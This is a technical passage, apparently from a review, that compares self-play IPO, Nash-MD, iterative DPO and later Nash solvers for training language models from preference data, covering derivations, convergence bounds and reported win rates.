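An even contest therefore pulls the two values of g together, and only a certain win pulls them η/2 apart. In a cycle, no choice of g can satisfy all the pairs at once, so training settles on a compromise. If both responses come from a fixed policy μ, setting the derivative with respect to g(a) to zero gives

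g(a) = η·P(a ≻ μ) + constant,

where P(a ≻ μ) is the probability that a beats a response from μ. Taking exponentials turns this into π(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x)·exp(η·P(a ≻ μ)), which is the best response to μ in the penalized game.

This is *offline IPO*, which trains a policy to beat the model that generated the dataset. The trained policy may still lose to other policies. For the judge with the 90–80–60 cycle, using data from a uniform π₀ and η = 100, offline IPO puts almost all the probability on A, so its policy has the same weakness against C as the reward-trained policy.

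*Self-play IPO* uses the same loss but samples both responses from the policy being trained. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as online IPO. Each gradient step holds the sampled responses fixed, so the derivation above still applies with μ = π. Training can have a fixed point only where the policy is the best response to itself, which makes it the Nash policy. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average update has the same direction as gradient ascent on the policy's penalized score against a frozen copy of itself. Neither result guarantees that training reaches the fixed point.

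In Ye and colleagues' loop, the trained preference model labels the self-play pairs, so this step needs no new oracle queries. But anyone reproducing it has to watch for two problems.

First, Ye and colleagues print the IPO target as 1/(2η), but their theory gives the penalty a weight of 1/η, which would make the target η/2. Calandriello and colleagues write the target as 1/(2τ), where τ is the penalty weight. Ye and colleagues' formula is therefore correct only if η now means the penalty weight instead of its inverse. Their experiments are consistent with that reading. As they raised η from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1.0, offline IPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 88% to 80% to 71%, as you would expect from a growing penalty. The value they chose, 0.1, corresponds to η = 10 in the theory.

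The other problem is that the loss didn't work as written. IPO failed to converge normally and performed poorly until Ye and colleagues divided each response's log-likelihood by its length. This stabilizes training but changes the fixed point. If every response had L tokens, the new fixed point would be the Nash policy for a penalty L times weaker. With 200-token responses, setting η = 10 would then have the effect of η = 2,000. When lengths vary, the penalty is weaker for longer responses, and the fixed point generally isn't the Nash policy for any single η. The trained model probably never got near this fixed point, in which case the learning rate and the number of training steps were much of the reason it stayed close to π₀.

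### The tournament

In theory, the enhancer should stay close to the main agent while making the comparison between them as uncertain as possible. Nobody has a formula for this uncertainty in a large neural network, so Ye and colleagues use rejection sampling, in which they draw n = 4 responses from the main agent and keep the best.

This does keep the enhancer close. If a reward model ranks the responses, the KL divergence between the enhancer and the main agent is at most

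log n − (n − 1)/n,

or 0.64 for n = 4. Ye and colleagues state this bound only for ranking by reward. For a tournament there is a simple weaker bound. A response can't win unless it is among the four draws, so its probability under the enhancer is at most four times its probability under the main agent. The divergence is therefore at most log 4, or 1.39, whatever the judge's preferences are.

It is less clear that the tournament finds informative comparisons. It selects responses that win, while Theorem 2 relies on comparisons whose results the learner can't predict. With a judge who ranks responses consistently and without noise, the best of four beats a fifth response 80% of the time. If the preference model already predicts these wins, it learns little from the labels. Searching for strong responses could still be useful, though not for the reason given in the proof, because it provides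 training data from the region that the main agent is likely to move into next.

A knockout tournament between four responses takes three comparisons instead of the six needed to compare every pair, but when preferences are cyclic, the winner can depend on the bracket. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round then wins the tournament.

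| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | A–C | C |
| A–C and B–D | C–B | B |
| B–C and A–D | B–A | A |

Any of the three can win, so the choice of "best" response depends partly on how the responses happen to be paired. Comparing all six pairs and keeping the response with the highest average win rate would remove this dependence, but would take twice as many comparisons.

### The 2024 experiment

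Ye and colleagues started from Zephyr-SFT-7B, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on example dialogues. They took 60,000 training prompts and 3,000 test prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They couldn't afford human labelers or a commercial model, so they used their LLaMA3-8B preference model as the oracle.

The offline baselines, DPO and IPO, were each trained on two responses per prompt, labeled by the same oracle. To evaluate the models, the oracle compared each model's responses to the test prompts with those of offline IPO. For AlpacaEval 2, a separate set of prompts, a version of GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the same GPT-4 version's responses.

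| Model | Win rate against offline IPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.1% | 4.63% |
| Offline DPO | 41% | 9.33% |
| Offline IPO | 50% | 9.36% |
| Online method | 78% | 17.67% |

(The paper's caption names offline DPO as the opponent in the first column, but the column heading and the 50% for offline IPO show that it was offline IPO.)

With 3,000 test prompts, the 78% win rate has a standard error of less than one point, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain it. The judge is a bigger concern, because the same model also labeled the training data, which gave the online method more opportunity to fit that model's particular preferences. The win rate is a fair measure of success in a simulation where this model stands for the true preferences, but it is weaker evidence of what other judges would prefer. For instance, offline IPO beat offline DPO 59% of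 the time under the oracle, yet the two were practically tied on AlpacaEval 2.

AlpacaEval 2 is therefore the better evidence, and the online method nearly doubled both baselines' scores on it. But Ye and colleagues report only win rates that aren't corrected for length, and AI judges tend to favor longer responses. Length can change which method ranks higher, as Zhang and colleagues found when they trained policies with the same online method, using either a Bradley–Terry model or their General Preference Model as the judge. With 2B judges, the policy trained with the General Preference Model had the higher uncorrected win rate after three rounds (45.6% against 42.1%), but its responses were 17% longer and its length-corrected win rate was lower (36.1% against 40.0%).

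The most important missing baseline is online DPO. The online method differed from the offline ones both in training on fresh responses and in using a preference model to solve for a Nash policy. Without a version of DPO that also trains on fresh responses, we can't tell how much each change contributed. The online method also queried the oracle more. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the method also uses the oracle to decide the tournament, which takes three comparisons per prompt before the final label, while the offline baselines needed one.

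Calandriello and colleagues compared online DPO with online IPO on a summarization task, using a 770-million-parameter model. They trained both methods with the same kind of preference model and tuned the penalty separately for each. PaLM 2, used as the judge, picked online IPO's summaries over online DPO's 60.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across training runs. This suggests that the choice of loss matters even when both methods train on fresh responses, at least for one small model on one task.

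Ye and colleagues also didn't test the enhancer separately, for example by drawing both responses from the main agent. And they didn't measure how close the final policy is to the Nash policy, which would require training a rival specifically to beat the final policy. The 78% win rate against offline IPO only shows that the final policy beats one opponent.

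## Choosing between this method, other Nash solvers and iterative DPO

Ye and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether solving a game works better than repeating DPO on fresh responses. This depends on how well a solver can find the Nash policy and how much that policy differs from the one iterative DPO would find.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues, who first posted their paper in December 2023, start from a given preference model and study how to compute its Nash policy. Ye and colleagues, who call the two papers complementary, study how to learn the preference model from noisy labels and leave computing the Nash policy to a solver. Their loop uses self-play IPO as the solver, but it could use Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues proposed, instead.

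Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent) takes many small steps. With a learning rate α, each step does the following:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy: π_mix(a|x) ∝ π_t(a|x)^(1−α/η)·π₀(a|x)^(α/η).
2. Measure each response's win rate against this mixture.
3. Set the next policy to π_mix(a|x)·exp(α·P(a ≻ π_mix)), rescaled to sum to one.

The mixture is geometric, meaning that it multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of averaging them. Munos and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

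KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − α/η)·KL(π*‖π_t) + 2α².

The first term shrinks the distance to the Nash policy, and the second is the error from taking a step of finite size. If α falls as 2η/(t + 2), the distance after T steps is at most 8η²/(T + 1). This is *last-iterate* convergence, because the current policy itself approaches π*. Many game solvers guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, and using that average requires storing every past model.

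The bound is loose. For the judge with the 90–80–60 cycle at η = 10, it is 800/(T + 1), but the untrained π₀ already has a distance of 0.086. The bound takes more than 9,000 steps to fall below that.

Language models also need some approximations. Nobody can sample whole responses directly from the geometric mixture, so Munos and colleagues blend the two models' next-token predictions, which gives a slightly different policy. They also keep the weight on π₀ fixed at β instead of shrinking it. Training can then settle only where the policy is the best response to a blend of itself and π₀, which generally isn't the Nash policy. They suggest that future work shrink β toward zero.

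The test task was summarizing Reddit posts. PaLM 2 judged 2,000 comparisons for each pair of models, so the sampling error is at most about 2.3 points.

| Model | Wins against starting model | Wins against RLHF baseline | Wins against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF baseline | 99.0% | 50% | 51.1% |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
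| Nash-MD, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| Best response to starting model (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The 59.8% is the best of several settings, and β = 0.25 did much worse than the values on either side of it. That suggests training runs vary by several points, so the real advantage is probably smaller. Munos and colleagues say they didn't design the test to rank methods, since the RLHF baseline learned from a reward model and the others from a preference model.

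The model in the last row was trained specifically to beat the starting model, yet it did so less often than the other models and lost badly to all of them. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited errors in the preference model. Offline IPO may have the same problem, because it also trains against a fixed opponent.

### Iterative DPO

Five of Ye and colleagues' six authors had already worked on the reward-based version of the problem. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, assume a Bradley–Terry judge and repeat this loop:

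1. Fit a reward model to all the comparisons so far.
2. Make the main agent the policy that maximizes this reward minus the KL penalty.
3. Choose an enhancer. If the starting dataset is diverse, π₀ will do. Otherwise, use the policy whose difference from the main agent is the most uncertain, within a limit on its KL divergence.
4. Draw one response from each policy for every new prompt, and ask the judge which is better.

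DPO combines the first two steps into one. The main agent and enhancer have the same roles as in Ye and colleagues' method, and the main change is that reward maximization replaces the Nash solver. The number of comparisons in the theorem also grows as d²/ε², but d is now the number of features in a linear reward model.

One of their experiments included a control that the 2024 game experiment lacked. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model with offline DPO on about 77,000 labeled pairs, and another with three rounds of DPO on the same number of labels, 52,000 of them for fresh responses. A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied all the labels. Its average score on held-out prompts was 0.27 for the starting model, 2.15 for offline DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. The iterative model beat the offline one 67% of the time according to this reward model, and 65% according to GPT-4, which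 judged only 100 prompts.

Fresh responses therefore help a lot even when the loss stays the same. They could explain much of the advantage of Ye and colleagues' online method over offline IPO.

Xiong and colleagues also ran iterative DPO with the same 7B starting model and prompt collection as the game experiment. Iterative DPO scored 30.5% on AlpacaEval 2 (24.2% after correcting for length), while the game method scored 17.7% without the correction. But the DPO run used a different labeler and picked the enhancer's response from eight samples instead of four, so these results don't show that DPO is the better algorithm.

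### Logistic and squared losses

With g(a) again standing for the rise in a response's log-probability, DPO's loss for a winner a⁺ and a loser a⁻ is

−log σ((g(a⁺) − g(a⁻))/η).

IPO uses its squared loss instead, with a target gap of η/2 for each labeled pair.

Suppose the data contain only one pair of responses, labeled many times, and the better response wins with probability p. DPO then separates the two responses' values of g by η·log(p/(1 − p)), and IPO separates them by η·(p − 1/2).

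| Win probability p | DPO's target gap | IPO's target gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41η | 0.10η |
| 0.75 | 1.10η | 0.25η |
| 0.9 | 2.20η | 0.40η |
| 0.99 | 4.60η | 0.49η |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.50η |

Real datasets usually label each pair once, so every winner appears to win 100% of the time. DPO then keeps widening the gap between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, unless other pairs constrain it or training stops early. IPO's loss instead sets a target of η/2 for that gap.

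The reward-maximizing policy and the Nash policy differ even when Bradley–Terry describes the judge perfectly. For two responses whose scores differ by 4, with a uniform π₀ and η = 1, reward maximization gives the better response a probability of σ(4), or 98%. That response wins 98.2% of direct contests, so its win rate against any mixture of the two is 0.482 higher than the other response's. The Nash policy therefore gives it a probability of σ(0.482), or 62%. Increasing the score gap to 10 barely raises the Nash probability, because a win probability can't go above one.

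The difference remains with a weaker penalty. At η = 8.3, the game also gives the better response a probability of 98%, but for a pair with a score gap of 1, the better response would get 87%, compared with 73% under reward maximization at η = 1.

With a Bradley–Terry judge, both objectives raise the probability of higher-scoring responses more, but they can still rank policies differently. Munos and colleagues construct an example with three responses and a restricted set of policies. The policy in that set with the highest average reward loses to another, though only by 50.5% to 49.5%.

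### The log-odds payoff

The disagreement disappears if the game's payoff is log(P*/(1 − P*)) instead of P*. For a Bradley–Terry judge, these log-odds equal r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂). Each player can then maximize its own reward regardless of the other's policy, and the better response in the example gets 98% again.

The first version of Ye and colleagues' February 2024 paper used this payoff. The final version uses the probability and says that its analysis would also cover the log-odds with slight modifications.

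When preferences are cyclic, the equilibrium under the log-odds payoff no longer guarantees that every rival loses at least half the time, because the players maximize average log-odds rather than win rate. For the 90–80–60 judge, the unpenalized equilibrium becomes about (0.348, 0.102, 0.551), and a rival that always answers B beats it 52.6% of the time. The payoff also becomes infinite whenever the judge gives a preference probability of 0 or 1.

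### Online DPO can approximate a Nash policy

DPO is much less prone to fail on cyclic preferences if the training pairs always come from the current policy, even though it assumes Bradley–Terry.

The best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate on the data, which here is its win rate against π. If the scores aren't far apart, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, so the fitted scores are approximately r(a) = 4·P(a ≻ π) + constant. Substituting them into the reward formula gives

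π(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x)·exp(4η·P(a ≻ π)).

This is the fixed-point condition for the Nash policy, with 4η in place of η. Online DPO with a given η therefore has roughly the same fixed point as the game with a penalty four times weaker.

The approximation works well in the cyclic example, where the Nash policy at η = 10 was (0.478, 0.159, 0.363). Fitting scores to pairs from this policy gives about 0.11 for A, −0.33 for B and 0 for C. With those scores and η = 2.5, the reward formula gives (0.479, 0.158, 0.363), almost the same policy, even though the scores predict the individual contests badly.

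This argument breaks down when one response is far better than the others, as in the example with a score gap of 4. It also doesn't show that training reaches the point where it could stop. And it applies only loosely to Xiong and colleagues' loop, which keeps its old data and draws half its responses from an enhancer. Still, it gives a reason to expect small differences between online DPO and Nash solvers once the penalty is tuned for each.

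### Later solvers

In each round, Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (Zhang et al., 2025) draws pairs of responses from the current policy, has a judge label them, and fits the next policy with a squared loss. It uses the labels directly in the loss, so it needs no separate preference model. Like Nash-MD, it keeps the new policy close to the same kind of mixture, but it measures win rates against the current policy.

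In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the game to n players, each competing against all the others. If every player starts from the same policy, the theoretical update is the same as with two players, because averaging over n − 1 identical opponents changes nothing. In the main version they trained, the other players are past versions of the model. Each update therefore takes several earlier policies into account, which should make abrupt changes less likely.

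| Solver | Measures win rates against | Keeps the new policy close to |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play IPO | current policy | π₀ |
| Nash-MD | mixture of current policy and π₀ | the same mixture |
| Iterative Nash Policy Optimization | current policy | mixture of current policy and π₀ |
| Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization | current policy | blend of several past policies |

### Convergence without a penalty

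The KL penalty makes the game easier to solve but changes its equilibrium. Wu, Huang and colleagues use an update without the penalty and guarantee that the average of the policies over T rounds approaches an equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. However, their algorithm returns the last policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The last policy can actually move away from the equilibrium. Suppose each step multiplies π_t(a) by exp(α·P(a ≻ π_t)) and divides by a constant Z to make the probabilities sum to one. Then

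KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π*‖π_t) = log Z − α·P(π* ≻ π_t).

If the equilibrium gives every response some probability, as in the three-way cycle, then every policy wins exactly half the time against it, and the last term is α/2. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least α times the average win rate of π_t against itself, which is also α/2. Unless π_t is already an equilibrium, log Z is strictly larger than α/2, so the KL distance grows at every step, whatever the learning rate.

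Two modifications can reverse this. Optimistic mirror descent predicts the next win rates from the last change, using 2·P(a ≻ π_t) − P(a ≻ π_{t−1}) in the exponent. Zhang and colleagues applied it to language models in 2025. An extragradient method takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, and uses them to redo the step from the original position. Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) (2025) develops this approach for language models. Munos and colleagues cite earlier game theory results showing that both kinds of method can converge in the last iterate.

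In a linear approximation near the equilibrium for the 90–80–60 judge with α = 1, each plain self-play step increases the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.75%, while a step of either modified method reduces it by about 0.75%. At that rate, the modified methods need about 300 steps to cut the distance by a factor of ten. Experiments with language models often run only three rounds, so these convergence results may have little to do with which method scores best.

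### Comparisons on the same prompts

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* has the most direct comparison with online DPO. Its solver, Nash Prox, is online IPO with a second penalty for moving away from a target model. Each method was used to train a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same data, and a separate 27-billion-parameter model judged the results.

| Contest | First model's win rate |
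|---|---|
| Nash Prox against online DPO | 53.4% |
| Nash Prox against online IPO | 56.3% |
| Online DPO against online IPO | 52.8% |

The 99.9% confidence intervals are ±1.7 points, so sampling error doesn't explain these differences. But they are small compared with online DPO's 93% win rate over the starting model. Online DPO also beat online IPO here, whereas Calandriello and colleagues found the reverse on summarization. The two results give no reason to prefer self-play IPO, the solver in Ye and colleagues' loop, over online DPO in general.

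Wu, Huang and colleagues compared solvers using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They repeated the evaluation with three different judges.

| Model | GPT-4 (1106 preview) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| DPO | 48.3 | 43.9 | 54.0 |
| Iterative Nash Policy Optimization | 49.3 | 47.8 | 56.2 |
| Multiplayer method | 54.1 | 49.2 | 57.2 |

All three judges rank the methods in the same order, which is reassuring. But Wu, Huang and colleagues describe their DPO baseline only as the standard implementation, so it probably didn't train on fresh responses each round. If so, the Nash methods' advantage over it could come from the data, as in Xiong and colleagues' experiment. The multiplayer method leads Iterative Nash Policy Optimization by only 1.0 to 1.4 points under the two newer judges, and by 4.8 points under the third, whose scores varied most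 between runs.

A reward model labeled the training pairs in this experiment, so the results can't show a benefit from handling cyclic preferences.

The same is true of *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), which compared three methods for three rounds each, using the same prompts and the same reward model as labeler: XPO, a version of iterative DPO with an exploration bonus; Iterative Nash Policy Optimization; and the paper's own solver, DENPO. DENPO had the highest average scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended prompts, and beat the default version of Iterative Nash Policy Optimization by 2 to 5 points. At one hyperparameter setting, Iterative Nash Policy Optimization fell below the starting model on every benchmark in every run, while DENPO stayed above it. Tuning can evidently matter more than the choice between these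 methods.

The choice of judge can also change the results. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports a re-evaluation of several publicly released 8B models trained with preference optimization. They had done well on AlpacaEval 2, but with GPT-4.1 as the judge on Arena-Hard, each scored below the model it started from.

Even with a reliable judge, a win rate against one opponent may not predict the result against another. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, one solver had a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the reference policy but consistently beat Nash-MD head to head. The paper calls this non-transitive, but it isn't a cycle, which would require the reference policy to beat that solver.

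Cycles between models don't prove that the judge has cyclic preferences, either. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the judge always prefers the higher of two numbers. The first model answers 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the second answers 1, 6 or 8, and the third answers 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times out of nine.

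### When each choice is reasonable

Iterative DPO is the sensible default when a reward model supplies the labels or when the judge's preferences are rarely cyclic. It needs neither a preference model nor a Nash solver, and it already trains on fresh responses, which account for most of the demonstrated gain over offline training. Reward maximization also continues to distinguish good responses from excellent ones after the win probability has saturated, which is useful if the scores are accurate enough.

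A Nash solver makes more sense when the judge's preferences among the model's own responses are cyclic. You can check this before training by drawing three responses per prompt and having the judge compare every pair, in both orders and more than once, to separate real cycles from noise. A Nash solver is also reasonable if the goal is to avoid losing to any rival, or if extreme scores are unreliable and you want to limit their influence.

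Among the Nash solvers, the evidence favors adding some restraint to plain self-play. Nash-MD at its best setting and Nash Prox beat their self-play counterparts, with win rates of 59% and 56%. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization is simpler when labels are cheap, because it can send every new pair to the judge. Ye and colleagues' loop is more attractive when labels are expensive, since its preference model can label any number of self-play pairs between rounds. To save labels in practice, though, the loop would also have to use that model instead of the judge for the tournament.
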